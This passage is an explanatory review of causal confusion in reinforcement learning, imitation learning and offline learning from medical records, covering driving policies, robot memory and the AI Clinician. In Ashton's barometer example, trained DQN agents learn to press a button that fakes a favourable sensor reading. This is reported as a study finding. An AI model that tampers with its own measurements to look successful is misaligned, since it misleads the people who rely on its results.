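An agent that collects its own data can still develop causal confusion, in which its policy relies on inputs that go with the right action in training but are not the reason for it. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*. Most earlier work had looked for causal confusion in imitation learning or in settings with hidden confounders. Lyle and colleagues found that many algorithms developed it when they explored too little, including some with formal PAC-MDP guarantees.

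As *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) explains, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee sets a limit, which holds with a chosen high probability, on how much experience an algorithm needs. The limit grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the accuracy required and a few similar quantities. The guarantee concerns how well the agent performs in the process it was trained on. An agent that uses the location shortcut performs perfectly in the plain T-Maze, so a guarantee of near-optimal reward there doesn't rule out the shortcut.

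As a remedy, Lyle and colleagues proposed that the agent explore by choosing actions that test which variables really have an effect. They reported that this avoided causal confusion better than existing methods on a range of tasks.

The other warning was about missing observations. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2021) imagined a dog in Scotland that wants to go for a walk. High air pressure usually brings sunshine on the next step, and low pressure usually brings rain. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can go out with or without a coat, wait, or press a button that sets the barometer to high. The dog gets 8 points for a walk in the sun without a coat and 4 for a walk in the rain with one. It loses 8 points if it goes out dressed wrongly for the weather, and 1 each time it waits or presses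 the button.

In Ashton's first experiment, high and low pressure are equally likely at each step, regardless of the previous step. After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 points on average. After a press, the reading is always high but the chance of sun is only 50%, so going out without a coat earns 0 on average, and the agent has already lost a point for pressing. The best plan is to wait for a genuine high reading.

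An on-policy method called A2C found this plan in all ten of its training runs and averaged 4.15 points. In all ten DQN runs, the dog instead pressed the button whenever the barometer was low and then went out without a coat, averaging 2.05 points. When Ashton made the pressure visible, neither method learned to press the button.

Ashton suggested that DQN failed because its buffer mixed high readings that followed a press with high readings that did not. The dog's observation is the same in both cases, so the network can only store one blended value for a high reading. The update rule passes this value back to the press that produced the reading. Waiting leads to a high reading only half the time, so pressing looks better than waiting as long as high readings have a higher stored value than low ones. A2C may have avoided this error because it learned only from its current policy. If that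 policy doesn't press the button, none of its high readings follow a press. Ashton did not test this explanation but noted that adding earlier actions to the observation might solve the problem.

Older experience therefore helped in the T-Maze but did harm here. The PPO agents received the signal, but their recent experience was too narrow to show that it mattered. The dog had plenty of varied experience but could not tell which high readings came from the button. Switching between on-policy and off-policy learning does not fix both problems. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim have since developed a version of DQN for biased data that may contain hidden confounders (*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

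### The advantage function as a partial remedy

Policy confounding may also depend on how a method scores each action. Methods such as PPO and REINFORCE raise or lower an action's probability in proportion to a score, which can be the action's Q-value or its advantage over the state's usual return. In theory, the choice between them doesn't change the average direction of the updates. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) argues that it matters in practice because each update uses only a limited batch of experience.

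Suppose that an agent's representation Φ contains only its location. Suau shows that the advantage can then be written as

advantage = (1 − P(s, a given Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − average Q of the alternatives)

The alternatives are all other combinations of state and action at the same location, weighted by how often they occur. The first factor is close to 0 for a combination the agent experiences nearly every time it is at that location, and close to 1 for a rare one.

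Suau calculated the effect for Key2Door, in the cell next to the door. Moving right opens the door and earns a point if the agent has the key, and earns nothing otherwise. The Q-values for moving right are therefore always 1 with the key and 0 without it, but the advantages change as the policy improves:

| Chance of taking the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
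|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as scores, every routine success strengthens the policy's tendency to move right in this cell, and a rare attempt without the key does not correct it. If the scores are advantages instead, routine successes eventually have almost no effect, while an attempt without the key produces a large correction.

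The table also suggests why random moves didn't help in the earlier Key2Door experiment. If an agent has two possible moves and picks at random one time in five, it still makes the best move 90% of the time, so it would have the key on nearly all its visits to the door.

Suau trained agents with PPO and REINFORCE on the same three tasks as before. Agents trained on Q-values did badly when the test version pushed them off their usual routes, but those trained on advantages did well in both versions. In the T-Maze, the advantage-trained agents kept using the signal throughout the maze. They also kept taking varied routes, which would have continued to supply evidence that the signal mattered.

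The PPO agents that failed on the ice had also used advantages, but Suau attributes their failure to a common default setting that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size. A batch of tiny advantages then has as much influence as a batch of large ones, so routine steps continue to drive the learning. PPO agents trained with this rescaling again did poorly in the test version of Key2Door. Larger batches improved Q-value training in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

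The evidence for this remedy comes from the three grids that Suau and colleagues designed to produce the problem, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. The mathematical result also assumes that the method estimates Q-values at least partly from the rewards that followed. If a network estimates them from the same reduced representation, the result no longer holds in that form. A larger weight also can't help when a batch contains no visits without the key.

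### Why false beliefs about danger persist

An agent that avoids an action can lose all further evidence about it. Suppose a delivery robot slips on a ramp because someone has spilled water there. If its policy now avoids the ramp, the robot will never find out that the ramp is usually dry. If the robot had wrongly rated the ramp as excellent, it would have used the ramp again and soon corrected the mistake. Denrell and March (2001) called this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They showed that any process that repeats successful actions will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones.

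A learner can come to undervalue an option without avoiding it entirely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average payoff so far is positive, and otherwise only once more. Its final estimate is the average of all the payoffs. On average, learners that start with an average of +1 end up at 2/12, or about 0.17, while those that start at −1 end up at −2/3, because one extra trial does little to dilute the bad start. Over all learners, the final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7% of them finish with a negative estimate of a neutral option.

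Better statistics don't entirely remove this effect. Denrell also considers learners that use Bayes' rule and correctly allow for how little data they have. Their beliefs are right on average, but in a comparable example 53.4% of them still end up with a negative belief. The bias fades if the learner keeps sampling, but complete avoidance prevents that. In *Predator or provider?*, modelled wild animals that have learned to avoid humans completely likewise can't learn to stay. Animals that gave more weight to recent encounters were more likely to avoid humans if any of the humans were dangerous.

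Avoidance can also create a false belief about what keeps the learner safe. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes rodents that received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then gave the animals a way to escape over a barrier and, at the same moment, switched off the shocks. Over the next 20 trials, the rodents jumped sooner and sooner. They were safe after each jump, but they would have been just as safe if they had stayed, and an animal that always jumps never observes this. The habit lasted for many trials but eventually faded, and after 270 trials the animals were staying past the point at which the shock used to come.

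In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) combined avoidance with the kind of ignored variable that misled the T-Maze agents. They asked 101 people to collect honey from hives of cartoon bees. The bees differed in four features, and only a particular combination of two made them dangerous. A friendly hive paid two cents and a dangerous one cost ten. Some participants learned whether a hive was dangerous only if they approached it, while others also learned about the hives they avoided.

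In a later test without feedback, people who had learned only from the hives they approached made the right choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the others. They were also more likely to follow a rule based on just one of the two relevant features. Someone who avoids all striped bees, for example, will never discover that the striped bees with six legs are friendly. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) later found that people still fell into this trap despite several changes that should have helped them avoid it.

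The evidence for the simpler hot stove effect is less settled. Denrell considers the experimental support good, but Rich and Gureckis wrote in 2015 that the effect of a single uncertain option had been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

Rich and Gureckis also ran the task on a simulated learner. It fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the options it approached, but not when it received the same amount of feedback on options chosen at random. The trap therefore depended on which options the learner had tried, not on how much data it had. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* found that children explored more in a similar task and learned its true structure better, so they may be less vulnerable. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, because the learner gives up on an option less quickly after a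 bad result. However, it also takes longer to abandon options that really are bad.

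## Why do robots and cars trained on demonstrations mistake effects for causes?

An imitation learner takes no actions of its own during training, so it can't run even the limited experiments of an exploring agent. It has only the recordings of an expert, who may be a person or an existing program. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from each observation. For N recorded pairs, it minimises

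average loss = (1/N) × Σ loss(π(o), a)

where *o* is an observation, *a* is what the expert did, π(o) is the action the network predicts, and the loss measures the difference between the two actions. Developers usually hold back some recordings and test the predictions on those as well, which gives the validation error.

The formula contains nothing about the expert's reasons. Any input that helps predict the action lowers the loss, whether it prompted the action, resulted from it or happened to be present. This often does no harm in a program that labels photographs, because labelling one photograph doesn't change the next. But a driving policy's actions affect its next camera images, so relationships that held throughout the recordings can disappear once the policy takes over from the expert.

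### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives images of the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first brakes only when the indicator is already on.

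Training favours a policy that follows the indicator because it makes few errors. Suppose the recording has ten frames a second, and in one hour the driver brakes 20 times for five seconds each. That makes 1,000 braking frames out of 36,000. If the indicator comes on and goes off one frame late, a policy that brakes exactly when it is lit gets 40 frames wrong, or about 0.1%. A policy that has to spot pedestrians, red lights and slowing cars will probably make more errors, at least early in training. But half of those 40 frames are the ones in which the driver started to brake. On the road, the indicator comes on only after the car brakes, so a policy that brakes only when the indicator is lit will never brake.

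The driver's previous action lit the indicator that is visible now. It also tends to match the driver's next action, because the pedestrian who made the driver brake is usually still on the crossing. The indicator and the next action are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other. This is why de Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder. If someone rewired the dashboard to switch the indicator on at random, the driver would ignore it. In the invented recording, P(brake given indicator on) is about 0.98, while P(brake given do(indicator on)) is about 0.03, the usual braking rate.

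### More information, worse control

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave policies a record of the expert's previous action in five simulated tasks. These were MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to leave a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, the record was a small symbol on the screen. In the other two tasks, it was an extra number among the inputs, and the comparison policy received random noise instead. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

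All the policies reached a validation error near zero, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert actions better than the other policies but scored an average of −4.0, compared with 15.0. They also scored lower in UpNDown (24.8 compared with 80.9) and Enduro (30.5 compared with 39.5).

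An earlier driving experiment had produced the same reversal without an added misleading symbol. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Each policy received the view through the windscreen and an overhead map of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the map also showed where the policy's own car had recently been. When a car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's built-in driver intervened.

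| Input | Prediction error on held-out driving | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without them | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Wang and colleagues measure prediction error as the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which they label perplexity. They give no unit for the distance. When they drew the map with north at the top instead of the direction of travel, past positions again improved the predictions and shortened the distance, from 235.85 to 96.70. They had added noise to the expert's actions every 30 seconds so that the recordings included recoveries from small errors, but the problem still occurred, and they attributed it to overfitting to the expert's data. De Haan and colleagues later reproduced the figures as evidence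 of causal confusion, since past positions reveal what the driver has just been doing.

A developer who chose between these policies by validation error would choose the worse driver, because an expert also made the held-out recordings, so they contain the same misleading pattern. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a network memorises its training examples and does badly on held-out ones.

### Cars that stay still and robots that repeat themselves

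Driving researchers call one common form of this failure the inertia problem. In nearly every frame of a car waiting at a red light, the car is stationary and the right action is to stay stationary. A policy that receives the car's speed as an input may therefore learn that zero speed means no acceleration. It then stops at a light and fails to move off. Like the indicator on the dashboard, the low speed is an effect of earlier braking.

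Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, measured the problem in a driving simulator. Their policies received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". They trained versions on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and counted the trips that failed because the car sat still with no throttle applied. The proportion of such failures rose with the amount of training data. In most test conditions, the policy trained on only 10 hours performed best. Most driving is uneventful, so the extra hours mostly added cruising and waiting, with comparatively few new examples of when to set off.

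As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encouraged it to pick up visual signs of how fast the car should go, such as a clear road or a green light, so it depended less on the speedometer. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the change raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

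The copycat problem is the same failure in a policy that sees several recent observations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a recording in which a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action gets every frame right except the one in which the driver switches from brake to throttle. If that policy controls the car, the car never sets off. The policy doesn't need the previous action as an input, because a network can infer it from how the view changed between the last two frames.

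This explains why, in earlier work, policies that saw one image often performed better than policies that saw several. The extra images should have helped, because one image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that even when extra images do help, copying can keep the policy from performing as well as it could. It also treats "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as names for the same problem.

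To look for copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, first on the expert's runs and then on those of cloned policies. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with about eight times less error in Hopper and nearly 40 times less for a humanoid. Clones with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward. Failure could partly cause this predictability, since the actions of a robot that has fallen over are also easy to predict. But individual runs also seemed to show copying. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

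### Robots that need a memory

A developer can avoid much of this by giving the policy only the current image, and many of the best robot policies work that way. But some tasks require memory. A robot searching six drawers for a key must keep track of which ones it has already opened.

In *BPP* ("Big Picture Policies"), Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied why memory still causes trouble for modern robot policies. One of their simulated tasks was to enter a fixed seven-digit password on buttons that changed places in every run. The policy had to remember how many digits it had entered, because the buttons looked the same after each press.

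Policies that saw a window of past images did better here than earlier work would suggest. One reason was action chunking, which means predicting a sequence of future actions rather than one. The researchers compared sequences of 10 and 50 actions by testing whether a simple classifier could read the number of buttons pressed from the network's internal features. From expert recordings to the policy's own runs, the classifier's error rose 7.2-fold with 10-action sequences and 2.9-fold with 50-action sequences. The longer sequences also raised the success rate, even when the robot carried out only the first 10 actions before predicting again. They made little difference to a policy that received the number of buttons pressed directly, so the benefit seems to come from reading the past more accurately. A likely explanation is that repeating the last action is a good guess for the next action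 but a poor one for the next 50.

They then trained the network to also predict the number of buttons pressed so far, which is exactly the information the policy needs. Its count became more accurate on expert recordings it hadn't seen. But on its own runs, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from about 56% to 19%. The network had apparently learned to count in ways that worked only when the presses looked like an expert's.

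Mark and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is coverage, the share of possible histories that the demonstrations include. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. If a robot can succeed or fail at each of ten grasps, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and a skilled operator will demonstrate only a few of them. After one missed grasp, the robot has a history unlike anything in its training data. The expert's narrow demonstrations limit the robot's evidence, much as agents in the Frozen T-Maze lost a correct rule because their own fixed routes stopped supplying evidence for it.

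Their remedy is to shorten the history to a few keyframes, which are images of events that matter to the task. In the drawer search, a keyframe shows the inside of a drawer that the robot has just opened. A general-purpose vision-language model checks the camera once a second for such events, and the policy sees only the current image and the keyframes so far. Ten failed grasps and one clean grasp then produce nearly the same input. On a real two-armed robot, the success rates were:

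| Task | Keyframes | Current image only | Window of past images | Window, plus training to predict past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Replace a mug | 60.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Take apart and rebuild a puzzle | 56.0% | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% |
| Average of the four tasks | 53.6% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% |

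In the marshmallow task, the policy with a window of past images sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty. It was following the order of events in the demonstrations, whether or not the grasp had worked. Training a policy to predict its past actions helped when those actions showed how far the task had progressed. It didn't help in the drawer search, because the robot pulls away from a drawer in much the same way whether it found the drawer empty or failed to pick up the key.

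Keyframes also have drawbacks. Someone has to specify which events count as keyframes, and the vision-language model takes three to five seconds to respond. If the model mistakes an empty-handed drop for a successful one, the robot may press the "finished" button too early.

### Learning only the correction

The problem takes a different form when a robot learns from an operator who corrects it. A large pretrained model, the base model, proposes each movement. When it goes wrong, the operator takes over, and a small add-on network learns to predict the difference between the operator's movement and the proposed one. The robot then adds the predicted difference to later proposals. Letting the add-on network see the proposal it corrects seems natural.

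Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, prove that this choice defeats the purpose. Let *b* be the base model's proposed action, *h* the operator's action and Δ the network's correction. The network should learn Δ = h − b, and its error is

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

The right-hand side is the error of a complete policy, *b* + Δ, that predicts the operator's action. If the network receives *b* as an input, it can represent any such policy by computing the whole action from the camera images and subtracting *b*. Each correction therefore corresponds to one complete policy with the same error, so learning the correction is equivalent to plain behavioural cloning. Suppose the base model proposes moving 5 mm to the right and the operator moves 3 mm. The network can get the 5 from its input and subtract it, but it still has to learn the 3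 from the images. A small network trained on a few corrections then has to solve the whole task in the situations where a much larger model failed.

Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the operator responds to the scene and not to the base model's proposal. That is their interpretation of the theorem, which itself shows that two learning problems are equivalent. A large enough network with enough corrections could still solve either. To fix the confusion, they withhold the proposed movement from the add-on network and give it only the movement's size.

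They tested the full method on a robot arm that had to push three types of plug into a power strip. Two hours of operator corrections raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% (from 3 to 16 successes in 30 attempts). Retraining the base model on the same two hours gave 20.0%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the proposal, because the method has other new parts. A simulated task, placing a soft pad on a target, gives more direct evidence. The base model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, the full method in 95.0%, and the same method with the proposal restored as an input in only 40.0%. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target and made small movements back and forth until time ran out. However, the restored version covered more of the target on average than the base model, at 50.9% against 39.3%.

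### Is the fault causal?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that researchers have misdiagnosed the problem. A shared cause of the observation and the action biases the estimate only if the learner can't see it, and they found no such hidden variable in the experiments with the added previous action. Behavioural cloning will recover the expert's policy if the recordings cover every situation, the network can represent that policy and the data is unlimited. On this view, the errors come from limited data or an unsuitable network, and distribution shift makes them worse.

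In their explanation, a cloned driver brakes when it shouldn't, so its next input includes "previous action: brake". In the recordings, that input nearly always came before more braking, so the policy brakes again. Each error makes the next one more likely and takes the car further from anything the expert demonstrated. If a policy errs on a fraction ε of the expert's states, the worst-case number of errors over T steps grows with T²ε. If an expert can correct the policy in the states it reaches, the number can grow as slowly as Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, these expressions give 10 errors and 0.1 errors.

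Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did well on common benchmarks. With 25 expert runs, a cloned policy scored 4,605 on a running task, compared with the expert's 4,487, although on a four-legged robot called Ant it scored 3,353 to the expert's 4,186. When Spencer and colleagues repeated experiments from earlier papers, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with better optimisation and different networks, the weak results improved. But they consider these benchmarks so easy that they don't reproduce the failures engineers see in real driving, so the good scores are little evidence of how well cloning works in cars.

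Both sides expect a policy to rely on the previous action and to control poorly despite low validation error. They disagree partly about terminology. Spencer and colleagues are right that a previous action the policy can see is not a hidden confounder. But causal confusion, as de Haan and colleagues define it, doesn't require one, because a network trained on limited data can depend on the wrong input even when it also receives the right one.

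Some observations can distinguish between the accounts. If limited data causes the problem, enough varied demonstrations should fix it. This happened in the mug task. As Mark and colleagues added demonstrations, the policy with a window of past images first got worse and then caught up with the keyframe policy. The inertia problem got worse with more data, but the extra hours added little variety. That result therefore doesn't contradict Spencer and colleagues, whose argument requires the data to cover every situation.

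A false association can also make a policy fail when the policy's own errors haven't caused the shift. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a simulated robot to pass a red cube from one hand to the other while six irrelevant cubes sat on the table. It succeeded in 89% of attempts, but in only 23% after the researchers removed the six cubes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained a robot policy that saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. When they swapped the camera positions, it never completed the task it had been told to do and often carried out one from the group it had seen from that view in training. Accumulated errors are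 unlikely to explain such a systematic mistake. In both studies the researchers changed the scene themselves, and the misleading cues were features of the scene, not effects of the robot's behaviour.

A third check is to give the policy the expert's own history up to the moment a traffic light turns green. A copycat policy gets this frame wrong before it has made any mistake of its own. Feedback then repeats the error, and the car never leaves the junction. For the copycat and inertia problems, the two accounts therefore describe successive parts of the same failure. Reliance on the wrong input determines which frames the policy gets wrong, and feedback determines how long the consequences last.

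Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden causes are a separate problem. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also distinguishes them from causal confusion among variables the learner can see. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), the learner chooses a route only once, so errors cannot build up, and it is tested in the same situations the expert faced. Methods that correct only for distribution shift provably make no difference in this example. In familiar conditions, the confounded policies score 0.721 and 0.688 against the expert's 0.750, a gap small enough to be mistaken for noise.

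### What the remedies require

The most general remedy is to ask the expert what to do in situations the learner gets into. In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the learner controls the robot, the expert labels the resulting observations with the right actions, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. The dataset then includes moments when the indicator is off but the driver would brake, which a policy that depends on the indicator gets wrong. This addresses both accounts of the problem, but it takes a lot of expert time. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of queries to do well in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. A human driver also can't safely demonstrate what to do in every dangerous position a half-trained policy might reach.

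When a good simulator is available, Spencer and colleagues propose using it instead of querying the expert further. Running the learner in the simulator shows which states it tends to reach, and training then gives more weight to expert examples from those states. This works only if the expert visited those states at least occasionally, so it can't teach a car to recover from a skid if the recordings contain no skids.

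To fix this, De Haan and colleagues searched for the inputs that matter. They trained one network while randomly switching inputs off, so it could act as a separate policy for any combination of inputs. They ran some of these policies in the task and used the returns to estimate which inputs helped. In MountainCar and Hopper, a few tens of runs were enough to identify the right inputs and recover most of the lost performance.

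For the Atari games, another network first compressed each screen into 30 numbers, which can be selected in more than a billion ways. After 1,000 runs, the Pong score rose from −4.0 to 11.6, close to the 12.3 that a policy using the same compression reached without the misleading symbol. The score rose from 24.0 to 66.3 in UpNDown but only from 28.2 to 32.4 in Enduro. The researchers also tried choosing between policies by asking the expert about the states where the policies disagreed most. This worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games, possibly because agreement with the expert doesn't reliably predict the score.

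Chen and colleagues applied the same search to their cube-passing robot and raised its success rate in scenes without the extra cubes from 23% to 82%. Training on scenes with varying numbers of cubes did slightly better, at 91%, when scenes with few cubes were as common as scenes with many. But this training required new demonstrations and a correct guess about what would change. The search requires a measure of success and somewhere safe to run bad policies, which is easier for a simulated robot than for a car.

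Removing a suspect input is much easier if the developer already knows which one it is. Masking the dashboard is enough for the brake light, and withholding the proposal helped the pad-placing robot. But a misleading input may also carry useful information, as the robots without a memory showed. Wen and colleagues tried to remove only the harmful information. They trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to make this difficult. The second network also received the correct next action, so training did not push the policy to discard information that the two actions had in common. The method improved performance across their simulated robot tasks without further access to the expert or the environment.

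Human gaze can suggest which parts of an image matter. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They trained each network to respond most strongly to the regions the person had looked at, and it needed no gaze data after training. Their method's improvement over plain cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari and 76% larger in driving.

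The method assumes that irrelevant things don't attract the expert's gaze, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. For example, a driver may glance at the dashboard. Gaze also shows only where the useful information is, so it may do little to prevent copying. A driver should look at the road ahead, but a network can also use several frames of that view to detect whether the car has just been braking.

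## What goes wrong when a policy is learned from records of past decisions?

An imitation learner copies recorded decisions, so it usually does no better than the people who made them. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to do better. It also learns from a fixed log, but the log includes rewards, which the learner uses to estimate the return from each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Some simpler methods just choose the action that usually came before a high return. Hospitals, for example, have years of records of which patients received which drugs and who survived. A learner can use these records without putting a patient at risk, but it can't try a drug to see what happens.

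The estimates can be wrong if the log omits a reason for the decisions, as the physicians' records omitted patients' ages. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that standard methods can then miss the best policy even when competent decision-makers produced the log and tried a wide range of actions.

### Confounding by indication

Doctors often give a treatment because the patient is very ill, and very ill patients are more likely to die. Death therefore follows the treatment more often than no treatment, and a learner may mistake the treatment for the cause of death. This is called confounding by indication, where the indication is the doctor's reason for giving the treatment.

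Suppose a hospital has 500 severe and 500 mild cases of a disease, and its doctors give a strong drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones:

| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in severe cases and by 5 in mild ones. When severe and mild cases are pooled, it seems to raise the death rate by 15 points, because 80% of the patients who received it had severe cases, compared with 20% of those who didn't.

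If the hospital recorded severity, a learner can correct for this. It calculates the death rates separately for severe and mild cases, then weights them by each group's share of all patients, which is one half:

everyone gets the drug: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

no one gets the drug: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

The adjustment also needs examples of both choices in each group. If the doctors had given the drug to every severe case, the log would contain no evidence of what happens to severe cases without it.

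If the hospital didn't record severity, the learner has only the bottom row of the table. Another hospital could have produced the same row by tossing a coin to decide which patients got a drug that really does raise the death rate from 18% to 33%. No calculation based on that row can tell the two hospitals apart, and data from a million more patients would only make the two percentages more precise.

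### Why a model rated asthma as protective

Effective treatment can also make a dangerous condition look harmless. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one of these models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

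The model had correctly learned P(death given asthma) under the hospitals' usual care. To decide whom to send home, doctors needed P(death given asthma and do(send home)), which was much higher. A policy based on the first probability would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept their risk of death low.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had a 0.86 chance of assigning a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. The figure was 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight people can read. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma error in a network, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have underestimated the risk to pregnant women for the same reason.

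About 20 years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model learned the asthma rule again. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients had received earlier or more intensive care too. An expert can delete such a rule from a readable model, but the model then ignores asthma and still can't estimate how dangerous it would be to send an asthma patient home.

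A test on held-out patients doesn't reveal the problem, because those patients received the same usual care. In his slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that these rules improve the model's score on such a test. He adds that the model would suit a health insurer, who needs to predict what will happen under usual care, but that it must be repaired before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

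### The AI Clinician

The pneumonia models only predicted risk, whereas the AI Clinician recommended treatments. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it to maximise survival at 90 days, using records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). Every four hours, it assigned each patient to one of 750 states and recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They estimated that its choices were better on average than the doctors'. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched its recommendations.

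The lower mortality could have another cause. Doctors may depart from a typical dose when a patient isn't responding well, in which case the patient's poor condition leads to the mismatch rather than resulting from it.

The estimate of the policy's value came from weighted importance sampling, a way to judge a new policy by decisions that other people made. Each patient's outcome gets a weight, found by multiplying this ratio over all the decisions in the patient's record:

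P(recorded action under the new policy) / P(recorded action under the doctors' policy)

The method then takes a weighted average of the outcomes. It can evaluate a policy of never giving the drug in the invented hospital. Everyone who received the drug gets a weight of zero. If the learner knows severity, each untreated severe case counts 1/0.2 = 5 times and each untreated mild case 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. The estimated death rate is then (5 × 50 + 1.25 × 40)/1,000 = 30%, which is correct. If the learner doesn't know severity, all untreated patients count equally and the estimate is 18%. The death rate under the doctors' actual decisions was 25.5%, so withholding an effective drug from everyone would appear to save lives.

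Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed a similar result in the original study, where a policy of giving no fluid or vasopressor scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. They argued that the evaluation lowered the doctors' score for unsuccessful attempts to save very ill patients, but left those patients out of the AI Clinician's score when it would have treated them differently.

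They also criticised the four-hour steps. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The record may then show a vasopressor alongside normal blood pressure, and a model could learn that patients with normal pressure need the drug. The step is too long to show the order of events, as in the driving logs, where braking and the brake light had the same time index.

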